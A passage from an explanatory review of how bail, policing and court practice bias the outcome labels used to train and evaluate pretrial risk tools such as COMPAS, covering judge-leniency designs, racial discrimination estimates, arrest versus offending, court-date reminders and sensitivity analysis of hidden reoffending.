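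Requiring payment for release can bias the outcome data if wealth predicts behaviour, which it may do even among people with the same record. For example, defendants with no car and an unreliable phone may miss more hearings. If they mostly stay in jail, data from released defendants will make defendants as a whole look more reliable than they are. If payment were unrelated to behaviour, the people who paid would resemble those who could not, and payment alone would not cause this bias.

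The judge's selection also has less effect on who is released among defendants with money. In the earlier two-group example, poor and better-off defendants were equally risky overall, but 14.2% of the poor defendants who were released reoffended, compared with 18.7% of the better-off. A model trained on the released defendants' conduct would therefore rate the better-off as riskier, whereas the release label made the poor look riskier.

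A common correction is to give released people more weight when few people like them were released. If one in four defendants of some type is released, each released defendant counts as four. This works only if release is as good as random among people with the same recorded facts, and it fails for types of defendant who are never released, because none of their outcomes are observed.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding artificial labels to the training data where human decision-makers consistently agree, so that a model can learn what the experts seem to know. The method is meant for cases in which agreement comes from expertise, but under money bail it may come from defendants' poverty. If homeless defendants are almost never released because almost none can pay, adding labels that mark them as high-risk would repeat the release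 label's error of treating inability to pay as a sign of risk.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Researchers can use differences in judges' leniency to test an algorithm without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a technique for this called contraction, which relies on courts assigning cases more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

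Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 miss court. The researcher has an algorithm choose the 10 people with the highest predicted risk among the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well. Those 10 were in fact released, so the records show whether they missed court. If 6 did, the algorithm would have left 12 missed appearances, against the strict judge's 14, with the same number of people released. The technique can test jailing more of the people the lenient judge released, but not releasing anyone he jailed.

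*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by largely the same team, applied this comparison to about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Adding detentions in order of predicted risk would have prevented more missed appearances than the stricter judges did with the same number of extra detentions.

The paper's estimate of up to 24.7% fewer missed appearances comes from a different calculation, in which the algorithm could also release people whom judges had jailed. By the same calculation, it could instead have cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed appearances. The main outcome was failure to appear, although the abstract refers to "crime". For this calculation, the researchers had to estimate how jailed people would have behaved if released, using data on released people with similar records.

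D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses newer methods for estimating the performance of such systems more efficiently. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed these methods and demonstrated them in a criminal-justice setting. The methods address the same problem, which is that the data for judging a new system come from the old system it might replace.

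### Why payment complicates leniency

Under money bail, a judge's release rate depends on defendants' wealth as well as the judge's leniency. Suppose two judges each see 100 poor and 100 better-off defendants. Judge Adams sets bail of $1,000 for 40% of each group, and all the better-off defendants can pay but none of the poor can. Judge Baker sets bail of $50,000 for 15% of each group, and nobody can pay. Adams jails 40 people and Baker jails 30, so Adams looks stricter. But every better-off defendant would prefer Adams, because he jails none of them and Baker jails 15.

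This affects how to interpret contraction. Adams picked out 80 people, and their bank balances determined which 40 stayed in jail. In the comparison, everyone the algorithm picks stays in jail. Some of its advantage over Adams may therefore come from removing payment rather than from better predictions. A court that used the algorithm only to decide who should have to pay bail would lose that part of the advantage.

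Released defendants also face different conditions. One has only promised to return, another has $5,000 at stake, and a third has to report to a caseworker. If these conditions change behaviour, a defendant has several possible outcomes on release instead of a single Y(1). *Quantifying Deterrence Effects in Judge Designs* (Pitman, 2024) develops methods to estimate how much New York City's supervised release programme raises court appearance. The programme largely replaced money bail there after the state's reform. The problem may be small for bail amounts. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, who study New York, cite two studies from similar settings that found no separate effect of the amount on defendants' outcomes.

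### Discrimination among defendants of equal risk

Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether judges discriminate. If judges release Black defendants less often than white defendants, the reason might be discrimination or a difference in risk, and nobody has observed the risk of those in jail. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) separates the two without knowing any individual's Y(1).

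They need only one unobserved number for each race, the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if everyone were released. The table shows how this works for one judge, using invented figures.

| Out of 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 75 | 70 |
| Released, no misconduct | 50 | 42 |
| Released, misconduct | 25 | 28 |
| Would commit no misconduct if all got out | 65 | 56 |
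| Would commit misconduct if all got out | 35 | 44 |
| Release rate among those who would commit none | 77% | 75% |
| Release rate among those who would commit some | 71% | 64% |

The first three rows come from court records. Together with the next two, they give the release rates at the bottom. For example, 50 of the 65 white defendants who would behave well were released. The racial gap in release rates is 2 percentage points among people who would behave well and 8 points among the others. The average gap, weighted by the size of these two groups, is about 4 points. The remaining point of the raw 5-point gap reflects the difference in risk.

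To estimate the missing shares, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull again used differences between judges. Courts assign cases almost at random, so if one judge released nearly everybody, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No judge in New York was that lenient, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released, separately for Black and white defendants, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

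The researchers started with all 1,458,056 arraignments in the city between November 2008 and November 2013. Removing cases that ended at the first hearing, among others, left 595,186 cases before 268 judges. In these cases, 73% of defendants were released before trial, including 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. When the researchers compared only cases from the same courtroom and period, the gap was 6.8 percentage points. By their most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points, or 62%, were a gap between white and Black defendants of equal risk. They estimate that 87% of judges contributed to the gap.

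Also adjusting for criminal history and type of charge reduced the 4.2 points to 3.5. The smaller number leaves out any discrimination that works through a defendant's record or charge. If the police arrest Black people more readily than white people, a judge who relies on arrest records will jail Black defendants more often than white defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct.

The result assumes that cases are assigned almost at random within each shift. This is plausible because a rotating calendar sets the judges' schedule, and defendants' characteristics were mostly unrelated to which judge they got. The result also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding who is released, and that the trend continues up to a release rate no judge reached. Nobody can check the last assumption directly, although other ways of extending the trend gave similar results. The estimate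 also takes recorded misconduct as given, including any effect of heavier policing on new arrests.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull count defendants who don't pay bail as detained, arguing that judges effectively choose between release and jail by setting a low or a high sum. But if a judge sets bail at $1,000 for a Black and a white defendant of equal risk, and only the white defendant can pay, they attribute the difference in release to the judge's decision. This suits their purpose, because the legal standard they apply, disparate impact, concerns the effects of a practice whatever its intent. However, it makes the 4.2 points a poor measure of what judges think of Black defendants. Payment is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the main finding also held under other definitions of release, and they considered one that compared release without conditions with any cash bail.

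### Discrimination by an algorithm

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied the same idea to a model trained only on the released defendants in the New York data. The model predicted misconduct from the current charge and criminal history, without using race or sex. They had it recommend release for the 73% of defendants with the lowest scores, to match the judges' overall release rate.

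The model recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants of equal risk. A simpler model, similar to a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points. Both gaps are larger than the judges' gap of 4.2 points. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* reports that an algorithm could reduce misconduct and racial disparities together. This does not necessarily contradict the larger gaps, because it is a claim about what a suitable rule could achieve, and a developer who trains a model on outcomes and picks a cutoff may not get such a rule.

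Most of the gap is among defendants who would commit misconduct if released. The researchers estimate that 34.6% of white and 43.6% of Black defendants are in this group. Together with their other estimates, this implies that the model would release about 65% of the white defendants in the group but only 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the rates are much closer, at roughly 85% and 83%. A fairness test restricted to these defendants could therefore miss nearly all of the discrimination.

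The researchers also calculated the gap using only the released defendants' outcomes. It was 1.2 points lower, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and they conclude that selective labels did little to distort this measurement. That is reassuring for New York, where nearly three-quarters of defendants were released and only 14.4% of all defendants were released after a judge had set money bail. It is weaker evidence about a place like Philadelphia, where detention and money bail were far more common. It also does not show that the model's predictions for individuals were right, since errors that affect both races equally would not appear in the gap.

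### What detention does to defendants

Release reveals Y(1), the outcome if a defendant is released, but over a longer period jail may also change what he does. Suppose Reed can't pay his bail and spends two months in jail. He loses his job, gets out owing rent and steals again within the year. His rearrest within two years would seem to confirm that he was dangerous, although he might never have stolen again if he had gone home on the first day. The forecast was of Y(1), but for people who stayed in jail, the later records contain Y(0), the outcome after detention.

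Researchers can estimate the effect of detention by comparing defendants who happened to get strict judges with those who got lenient ones. If strict judges jail 40% of defendants and lenient judges jail 30%, and courts later convict 52% of the first group and 50% of the second, there are 2 extra convictions for every 10 extra detentions. Dividing 2 by 10 gives an estimate that detention raises the chance of conviction by 20 percentage points for people whose release depended on the judge.

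Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used this approach in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, with court and tax records from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade. They found that detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. A detained defendant may accept a plea deal that lets him go home, even if he might have won at trial. Detention also reduced later employment in the formal economy. Detention had no net effect on new crime, because it prevented some offences before trial but increased offending afterwards.

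The effect on convictions matters for prediction because risk tools count earlier convictions as a sign of danger. A man who couldn't pay bail at 20 is more likely to have a conviction on his record at 25 than an equally risky man who paid, so a model may give him a higher score. His past poverty raises his score even if the label is now rearrest and nobody uses money bail any more.

Comparisons of this kind work only if stricter judges are stricter with everyone, or at least on average with each type of defendant. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) shows how this condition can fail, using an example in which judges decide whether people are liable for negligence. One judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while another finds 55% and 45% liable. The first judge finds more people liable overall (59% against 51%) but is much more lenient with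 careful people.

Money bail can produce the same pattern. Judge Adams jails 25 more poor people than Judge Baker but 15 fewer better-off ones. Suppose jail raises the chance of conviction by 10 points for the poor and by 30 points for the better-off, who have more to lose by staying in jail. Adams's defendants would then have 2.5 more convictions among the poor and 4.5 fewer among the better-off, or 2 fewer overall, although he jailed 10 more people. The usual calculation would give a 20-point drop in the chance of conviction from jail, even though jail raises that chance for both groups. The example is extreme, and a study with many judges would probably have a smaller error. But a researcher who knows only release rates cannot tell whether judges differ in how many people they want to hold or in how much bail they set.

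### Release as a treatment in the COMPAS data

The two-year rearrest label in the COMPAS file covers both people who were released immediately and people who spent months in jail. It therefore mixes outcomes under release, Y(1), with outcomes under detention, Y(0). In *Doubly Robust Counterfactual Classification*, Kim, Kennedy and Zubizarreta (2023) tried to predict Y(1) for everyone by treating release as a medical study treats a drug.

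They inferred release from the jail dates, counting defendants as released if they left jail within three days of arrest, because Florida law generally requires a bail hearing within two days. They used the age, sex, race, number of earlier arrests and charge level of 5,787 people.

Their method combines a model of the chance of rearrest among released people with a model of the chance of release. Suppose that for men like Reed the first model gives 30% and the second gives 60%. The method gives every man a starting value of 0.3. For each released man, it then takes his outcome (1 if rearrested, 0 if not), subtracts 0.3, divides by 0.6, and adds the result to his starting value. A released man who is rearrested gets 0.3 + 0.7/0.6 = 1.47, one who is not gets 0.3 − 0.3/0.6 = −0.2, and a jailed man stays at 0.3. Only the average of these values is meaningful. If the true rearrest rate is 40%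 rather than 30%, the average is 0.6 × (0.4 × 1.47 − 0.6 × 0.2) + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.4, which is correct although the first model was wrong. The method is called doubly robust because it also works if the first model is right and the second is wrong.

The final classifier reached an AUC of 0.718, a moderate improvement over 0.692 for a version that used only the first model and 0.688 for the raw COMPAS score. The AUC is the chance that a person with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

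Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model but not against missing information. Kim and colleagues assume that nothing outside their data affects both release and rearrest, which is hard to believe with only five recorded facts. Judges see more than these. Wealth also helps decide who gets out within three days, and it may be related to rearrest through housing, work or policing. The method also assumes that every kind of defendant has some chance of release and that "released" means the same thing for all of them.

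The three-day rule also introduces errors. A man whose sister raises his bail on the fifth day counts as incarcerated, even if he then spends nearly two years at home. These errors probably depend on wealth too, since a defendant with savings can pay on the first day, while one who has to borrow from relatives may need a week. Kim and colleagues expect their method's advantage to grow with more information about defendants and how they came to be released. For Broward County, that would include the bail amount and whether anyone paid it.

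## Rearrest and missed court dates as alternative labels

Even if researchers knew what every jailed defendant would have done if released, they would still have to choose which outcome a model should predict. The main alternatives to release as a label are rearrest for any offence, rearrest for violence, conviction, self-reported offending and failure to appear. None of them marks a defendant as risky simply because he couldn't pay bail, but poverty can affect each in other ways.

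### Rearrest for any offence

Definitions of rearrest vary. *Triage Score* (2026), which draws on a randomised trial of a risk score in Utah, counts a new crime whenever the police arrest or cite a defendant for an offence that can carry jail time. The COMPAS file, which comes from Florida, requires a jail booking, so a defendant who is only cited for shoplifting could have a label of 1 in Utah and 0 in Florida. Under either definition, the label misses undetected crimes and includes some mistaken arrests.

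The chance of rearrest depends on how often somebody offends and on how likely each offence is to lead to an arrest. If that likelihood is *q* for every offence, independently of the others, a person who commits *k* offences has the following chance of at least one arrest:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Suppose two men each carry illegal drugs on five occasions. One lives where officers often stop people, and has a 10% chance of arrest each time. The other has a 2% chance. Their chances of being rearrested at least once are 41% and 10%, although they did the same thing. Poverty can also raise the chance of arrest within a single neighbourhood, since a man who uses drugs in his own flat is harder to catch than one who sleeps outside and uses them there.

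Surveys of drug use provide a check on arrest data that does not depend on the police. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. Part of that gap could come from differences in selling, or in how often and where people use drugs. But selling can't explain why Black people are arrested for marijuana possession at about twice the rate of white people despite equal rates of use.

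Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that heavy policing also distorts a defendant's criminal history. Someone whom officers stop often will have more prior arrests and a higher chance of rearrest, so prior arrests will predict rearrest well even among people who behave identically.

### Arrests for violent crime

According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), a common remedy for racial bias in arrest data is to predict only arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias than arrests for minor crimes.

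Fogliato and colleagues give three reasons for this belief. Police have much less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a violent crime. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims report in surveys. Several earlier studies also found that police arrested Black violent offenders less often than white ones.

To test the idea, Fogliato and colleagues used reports of individual crimes that police in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept violent incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. That left about 3.5 million incidents, three-quarters of them simple assaults, which involve no weapon or serious injury. The reports describe the offender even when no one was arrested, so the researchers could calculate how often a reported offence led to an arrest.

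| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

If these rates are taken at face value, a model trained on violent rearrest would understate Black offenders' risk relative to white offenders', whereas the usual concern is that it would overstate it.

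Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

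Suppose two men, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 20% chance of committing a simple assault that the police hear about. At those arrest rates, the man in Memphis would have about a 5% chance of being rearrested for it, and the man in Nashville about 11%. Somebody likely to commit rape would also get a lower score than somebody equally likely to commit aggravated assault, because rape leads to an arrest much less often.

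In most states, police agencies with larger shares of Black offenders had lower arrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving the less serious kinds of violence when the victims are Black, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The records don't show which explanation is right. The study measured race, not income, but if the same holds for poor neighbourhoods in general, living in one could raise a defendant's chance of a drug arrest while lowering his chance of an arrest for assault.

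The researchers also estimated how race related to arrest after adjusting for details such as injuries, weapons and the police agency. The difference nearly disappeared for both kinds of assault, but the odds of arrest for robbery remained about 27% higher for white offenders. The estimates depended on which crimes were in the sample, and for some offences they changed direction, so no single figure for the effect of race is reliable.

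The main weakness of these data is that they include only crimes known to the police. Many victims never report violent crimes, and Black victims generally report them more often than others do. Most of the violence in the data was between people of the same race, so this difference in reporting could matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that victims reported 50% of simple assaults by Black offenders and 38% of those by white offenders. Multiplying these reporting rates by the arrest rates in the table would remove the gap between the groups, with about 22% of all assaults in each leading to an arrest.

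Some agencies' records may also omit crimes that led to no arrest, victims can misdescribe offenders, and most Hispanic people are recorded as white. The records don't identify offenders, so nobody can use them to work out how likely a particular repeat offender is to be caught eventually.

Arrests for violent crime are a better label than drug arrests in one respect, because the study found little evidence that police arrest Black offenders too readily for reported violence. But whether someone who commits a violent crime gets this label still depends heavily on where he lives and which crime he commits.

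### The shortage of violent rearrests

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai blame the bias of COMPAS on the decision to treat rearrest as reoffending. In their view, the scores are biased as predictions of crime but not as predictions of rearrest. They also describe a trade-off for designers. Violent rearrests are closer to what a court cares about, but may be too few to train a model. Rearrests for any offence are plentiful, but include arrests for offences such as drug possession, by people who are unlikely to hurt anybody.

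Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of released defendants are rearrested for a violent offense and 30% are rearrested for any offense. A developer estimating these rates for one type of defendant, with 200 such people in the data, would expect 6 violent rearrests and 60 rearrests in total. The typical chance error is about 2.4 people, or 40%, for violent rearrests and 6.5 people, or 11%, for all rearrests.

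More records would reduce the chance error in the violent rearrest rate, but they would not remove the effect of policing from the rate for all offences. That favours the violent label for anyone with enough data. Combining records from several cities provides more data, but it mixes places like Memphis and Nashville in one model. Fogliato and colleagues note that a jurisdiction can avoid this by building its own tool, but that most don't have the data.

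Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that rearrest is the source of the bias, but their evidence is weaker than their argument. They estimate that Black defendants in the COMPAS data get risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They say this comparison controls for socioeconomic status, which the data do not record. They also treat another study's finding of a racial gap of about 11% in pretrial detention as a strong indication, though not proof, that biased arrests explain their result. Detention is a different decision made by different people, so the similar size of the two gaps could easily be a coincidence.

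Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then adjusted a model so that it rated Black and other defendants as high-risk at similar rates. The number of Black defendants wrongly rated high-risk fell from 63 to 2, while the number rated low-risk but later rearrested rose from 107 to 250. The paper swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" between sections, and these figures are read using the definitions in its conclusion. They argue that the extra missed rearrests need not make the public less safe, because rearrest is a biased measure of crime.

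Whether they are right depends on how the bias arises. If the police arrest innocent people, or arrest people for trivial offences, it matters little if a model fails to predict those arrests. But if the bias arises because white offenders escape arrest more often, the Black defendants who were rearrested did reoffend, and the errors are in the records of white defendants who reoffended without being arrested. Rating more Black defendants as low-risk would not correct those records.

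### Conviction

A conviction label excludes many mistaken arrests, because a court must find the defendant guilty or accept a guilty plea. It also misses more crimes than rearrest does, because a case against a guilty defendant can fail if the evidence is thin or the prosecutor drops it. Corbett-Davies and Goel write that Black and white people who commit the same offence are often convicted at different rates too.

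Using conviction as the label also reintroduces the effect of bail, because detention makes people more likely to plead guilty. Suppose the police arrest two men for similar thefts, with equally weak evidence. One pays his bail, and the prosecutor eventually drops the case. The other can't pay, and after three weeks in jail he pleads guilty so that he can go home. Both would have a rearrest on record, but only the poorer man would have a conviction.

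Comparing arrests with convictions is also a doubtful way to measure bias in arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that police arrest Black people for violent crimes at a much higher rate than white people but that courts convict them at a lower rate, and they take this as evidence of biased arrests. The gap might instead reflect reluctant witnesses or prosecutors' choices. Their arrest data are also from 2015, while their conviction data are from 2006.

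### Self-reported offending

Researchers can also ask people what crimes they have committed, which captures offences that police and courts never recorded. According to Fogliato and colleagues, such research suggests that most offenders commit only a few crimes a year, while a small group commits more than 100 and has a low chance of arrest for each one. Rearrest may still identify that small group fairly well, because even with a 1% chance of arrest per crime, someone who commits 100 crimes has a 63% chance of at least one arrest.

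People may forget or lie about their crimes, however, and few defendants would admit a new one to a court that could punish them for it. Self-reports therefore come mostly from confidential research. Much of it covers young people in a few places. Pathways to Desistance, for example, followed adolescents in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, for years. Fogliato and colleagues warn against assuming that the results apply to older people or other areas. Poverty could also affect who is in the data, because people who often move or lose their phones are hard to interview again. Self-reports are more useful for checking arrest data than for training a model that courts would use.

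### What a missed court date records

Failure to appear measures a different construct, whether a defendant will return to court. The Utah trial counts a failure when the court issues a bench warrant (an order for arrest) after a defendant misses a required date. But Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* that judges sometimes excuse people, for instance because they are ill. A label based on warrants therefore partly reflects how forgiving the judge is.

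A missed-court-date label also reflects how many hearings a defendant has, since a defendant whose case lasts longer has more chances to miss one. In a study of public defender clients in Santa Clara County, California, 12.1% of those who got no reminders received a warrant at the first hearing, and 20.7% received at least one by the end of the study.

The larger problem is that the label doesn't record why a defendant missed court. A defendant who leaves the state or hides to avoid his case gets the same label as one whose manager wouldn't give him the morning off. LkldNow's *Polk County launches bus pass program to help residents get to court* describes people in Florida who miss hearings because a promised lift never came or because they can't afford the bus. Some face charges of driving on a suspended licence, so they can't legally drive themselves.

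Poor people miss court more often. *End-to-End Optimization and Learning of Fair Court Schedules* (2024) reports that poverty is more closely and consistently associated with missed dates than race, gender or age. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) found that people in New York City with summonses for minor offences missed 53% of their dates if they lived in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and 37% if they lived in the richest fifth.

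### Redesigned summonses and text reminders

Fishbane and colleagues suspected that many of these people didn't know or remember when to go. The city's old summons form, which officers handed out for offences such as drinking in public, had the court date near the bottom and the warrant warning only on the back. The researchers helped the city move the date and place to the top and print the warning in bold on the front.

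Officers switched to the new form at different times, mostly when they ran out of old ones. The researchers compared the last people to get an old form from each officer with the first to get a new one. The new form reduced missed dates by 6.2 percentage points, from 47% to about 41%. In a separate experiment, 38% of New Yorkers who had just looked at the new form could recall the court date, compared with 19% of those who had looked at the old one.

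The second study randomly assigned 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number to receive either three text messages in the week before court or none. The texts cut missed dates from 37.9% to 29.9%. In a trial in New York state, phone calls reduced missed dates from about 19% to 12%, according to J-PAL's *Using simple reminders to reduce failures to appear in court* (2023), a summary by a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes.

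Emanuel and Ho (2022), in *Tripping through Hoops*, found an effect of similar size in another court, which mostly hears traffic cases. The text messages in their study also included information about services that few people had used or known about, such as free childcare during hearings and the option to reschedule. More people then rescheduled.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list three other trials, by Chivers and Barnes, by Lowenkamp and colleagues, and by Owens and Sloan, in which the effect was not statistically significant. Their own trial found a clear effect, but a smaller one than in New York.

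| Trial of text reminders | People | Missed court without texts | Change with texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishbane and colleagues, 2016–17 | 23,243 | 37.9% | −8.0 |
| Chivers and Barnes, 2017 | 946 | 22.5% | +1.8 (not significant) |
| Lowenkamp and colleagues, published 2018 | 10,228 | 13% | −2 (not significant) |
| Emanuel and Ho, 2018–19 | 30,870 | 21% | −8.2 |
| Owens and Sloan, 2021 | 1,096 | 50% | −6 (not significant) |
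| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, 2022–23 | 5,709 | 12.1% | −2.5 |

The texts in Santa Clara prevented about a fifth of the warrants, much the same proportion as in New York, but the result looks weaker because fewer people there missed court to begin with. The Santa Clara participants also included people charged with felonies, who benefited about as much as those charged with misdemeanours. Of the three trials without a significant effect, two still recorded fewer missed dates, and two were small.

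Free transport has less support so far. In *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?*, Brough, Freedman and colleagues (2022) tested free public transport for public defender clients in Seattle, for two to three months in the most generous version, and found little evidence that it reduced missed court dates. But the trial had only 468 participants, according to J-PAL, and COVID-19 disrupted it. If 20% of people normally miss court, comparing two groups of 234 gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in Santa Clara.

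### Reminders and the idea of flight risk

Courts and developers often describe the chance of a missed court date as "flight risk". A text message reminder can't do much to stop somebody who has decided to flee. If a reminder brings someone to court, they probably weren't fleeing, and missing the date would have been a poor example of flight in the training data.

In the New York text study, this applies to about 8 of every 38 missed dates, or 21%. Some of these people may have planned to skip court until a text warned them about the warrant, which would make the texts a deterrent as well as a reminder. But one version of the texts didn't mention any penalty and still prevented 16% of missed dates, and people who came to court because of a warning were hardly fleeing.

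The 21% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all innocent absences. Besides any who absconded, the people who still missed court include those who had changed their number, had no one to look after their children or couldn't get away from work. Emanuel and Ho found that most people who missed their first date later dealt with the case by clearing the warrant or paying what they owed. A defendant with a 30% risk of failing to appear may therefore have a far smaller risk of absconding.

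A defendant's risk of missing court also depends on what the court does. A model trained on New Yorkers who got no text reminders would predict that 38% of similar people will miss court. If the city then started texting everyone, that prediction would be about 8 points too high, even though the defendants were no different.

The error would be largest for poor people. Texts reduced missed dates by 12.5 points, or 27%, among people from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and by 6.4 points, or 19%, among everybody else. By these figures, the gap between the two groups shrank from roughly 13 points to 6 or 7. So about half of the apparent extra flight risk among people from poor neighbourhoods disappeared when the court sent three texts. This analysis was exploratory and used the wealth of neighbourhoods, not individuals, and the effect of the redesigned form did not clearly differ between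 the groups.

A missed date can also turn into a rearrest. Police rarely search for people with bench warrants, but may arrest them at the next traffic stop. In Santa Clara, 6.6% of clients who got no reminders were jailed because of a missed date, compared with 5.2% of those who got them. Emanuel and Ho found no such effect on jail bookings in their court, where people could clear a warrant at a time of their choosing. The COMPAS file leaves out arrests for missing court, but a developer who counts every new booking could label someone a reoffender for missing a court date, even if the reason was a missed bus.

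## Estimating the intended outcome from a biased label

A developer who knew exactly how rearrest, or any other label, differs from the construct could correct the error with simple arithmetic. Developers cannot learn this from the records alone, so every method for estimating the construct needs a fact or an assumption from outside the data.

### Hidden offending and the COMPAS error rates

The most cautious method is sensitivity analysis, which means assuming some amount of error, calculating how far it could move a result, and repeating this for other amounts. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, applied it to rearrest. They call somebody who reoffends without a rearrest a hidden recidivist, and write α for the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists. The basic version assumes that the police never arrest people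 for crimes they did not commit, and that no Black defendants are hidden recidivists. (The second assumption is less strange than it looks, because α can stand for the extra hidden offending among white defendants. The paper's supplement drops it.)

In the COMPAS file, an α of 0.12 corresponds to the 296 hidden reoffenders of the earlier example, enough to raise the white rate of reoffending to the Black rate of 51%. The effect on the error rates depends on how many of the 296 had medium or high scores. If that number is *h*, the corrected rates for white defendants are:

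False positive rate = (349 − *h*) / (1,488 − 296)

False negative rate = (461 + 296 − *h*) / (966 + 296)

Here 349 is the number flagged among the 1,488 white defendants who were not rearrested, and 461 is the number missed among the 966 who were. Nobody knows *h*, but it must lie between 0 and 296, which limits what the true rates can be.

| | White, as recorded | White, if none of the 296 were flagged | White, if 52% were flagged | White, if all were flagged | Black, as recorded |
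|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 29% | 16% | 4% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 60% | 48% | 37% | 28% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 59% | 59% | 77% | 94% | 63% |

The middle case uses 52% because that is how often the score flagged white defendants who were rearrested. In every case, the false positive rate stays below that of Black defendants, and the false negative rate stays above theirs. In this calculation, the gaps would remain even if both groups reoffended equally often. This counts against the view of some COMPAS defenders that its unequal error rates are a by-product of unequal rates of reoffending.

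Fogliato and colleagues also prove that, for any α, the true gap in false negative rates can be smaller than the measured gap only if the score flags more than 52% of hidden recidivists. The true gap in false positive rates can be smaller than the measured one only if the score flags fewer than 23% of them. Both conditions cannot hold at once, so at least one of the true gaps is at least as large as the measured gap.

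Northpointe's side of the dispute is more fragile. Its defenders showed that COMPAS was calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had about the same rate of rearrest. On a test that looks for an overall shift between the races, an α of 0.04, or about 100 people, could break calibration with respect to reoffending. An α of 0.07, or about 170 people, might break it whatever their scores. On a test that compares the races score by score, 20 hidden recidivists are enough if they all have a score of 8, where the recorded gap is already widest. If the police miss at most a tenth of white reoffenders at any score, the number rises to 30.

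The 20 are unlikely to all have the same score, and a simulation in the paper's supplement suggests that hidden recidivists would be scattered across the scale. Whether α is positive depends on the offence. Drug arrests suggest that white offenders escape arrest more often, but the later study of violent crime by Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues found that they escape it less often for reported offences. So the small thresholds show that rearrest data cannot establish that COMPAS is calibrated, but they don't show that it is miscalibrated.

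The range for overall accuracy is also wide. Measured against rearrest, COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants. Measured against reoffending, its AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 if α is 0.05, and from 0.51 (barely better than chance) to 0.84 if α is 0.12.

In Pennsylvania the same method casts doubt on an apparent bias. The state's sentencing commission had reported that its risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have that tool, so they built one from records of everybody sentenced in the state's criminal courts between 2004 and 2006, and found the same problem when they tested it on 55,031 people. An α of 0.03 would be enough to explain it. On the score-by-score test, the discrepancy disappears with 1,001 hidden recidivists, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders. If α were above 0.13, the tool might even underestimate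 the risk of white offenders. A developer who lowered white offenders' scores to match the arrest records could therefore be adding an error. (One passage of the paper describes the tool as underestimating white offenders' risk, but hidden white offending could only explain an overestimate.)

A researcher can try to estimate hidden offending instead of assuming its rate, but only by making another assumption, such as that some identifiable type of defendant is certain to reoffend. If the police rearrest 85% of those defendants, the other 15% must have reoffended without being arrested. The supplement applies two versions of this idea to COMPAS. Under one, 12% to 18% of white reoffenders escaped arrest, depending on the prediction model. Under the other, about 55% did. Fogliato and colleagues consider the underlying assumptions unlikely to hold.

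### Features that make predictions worse

Another approach is to keep the label and change the features. Developers often give a model every feature they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that a feature can improve predictions of the proxy but worsen predictions of the intended outcome.

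Let *Y* be the construct, *Y′* the proxy label, *X* the features already in the model and *Z* the feature the developer might add. The developer should leave *Z* out if:

sign of Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) = −sign of Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*)

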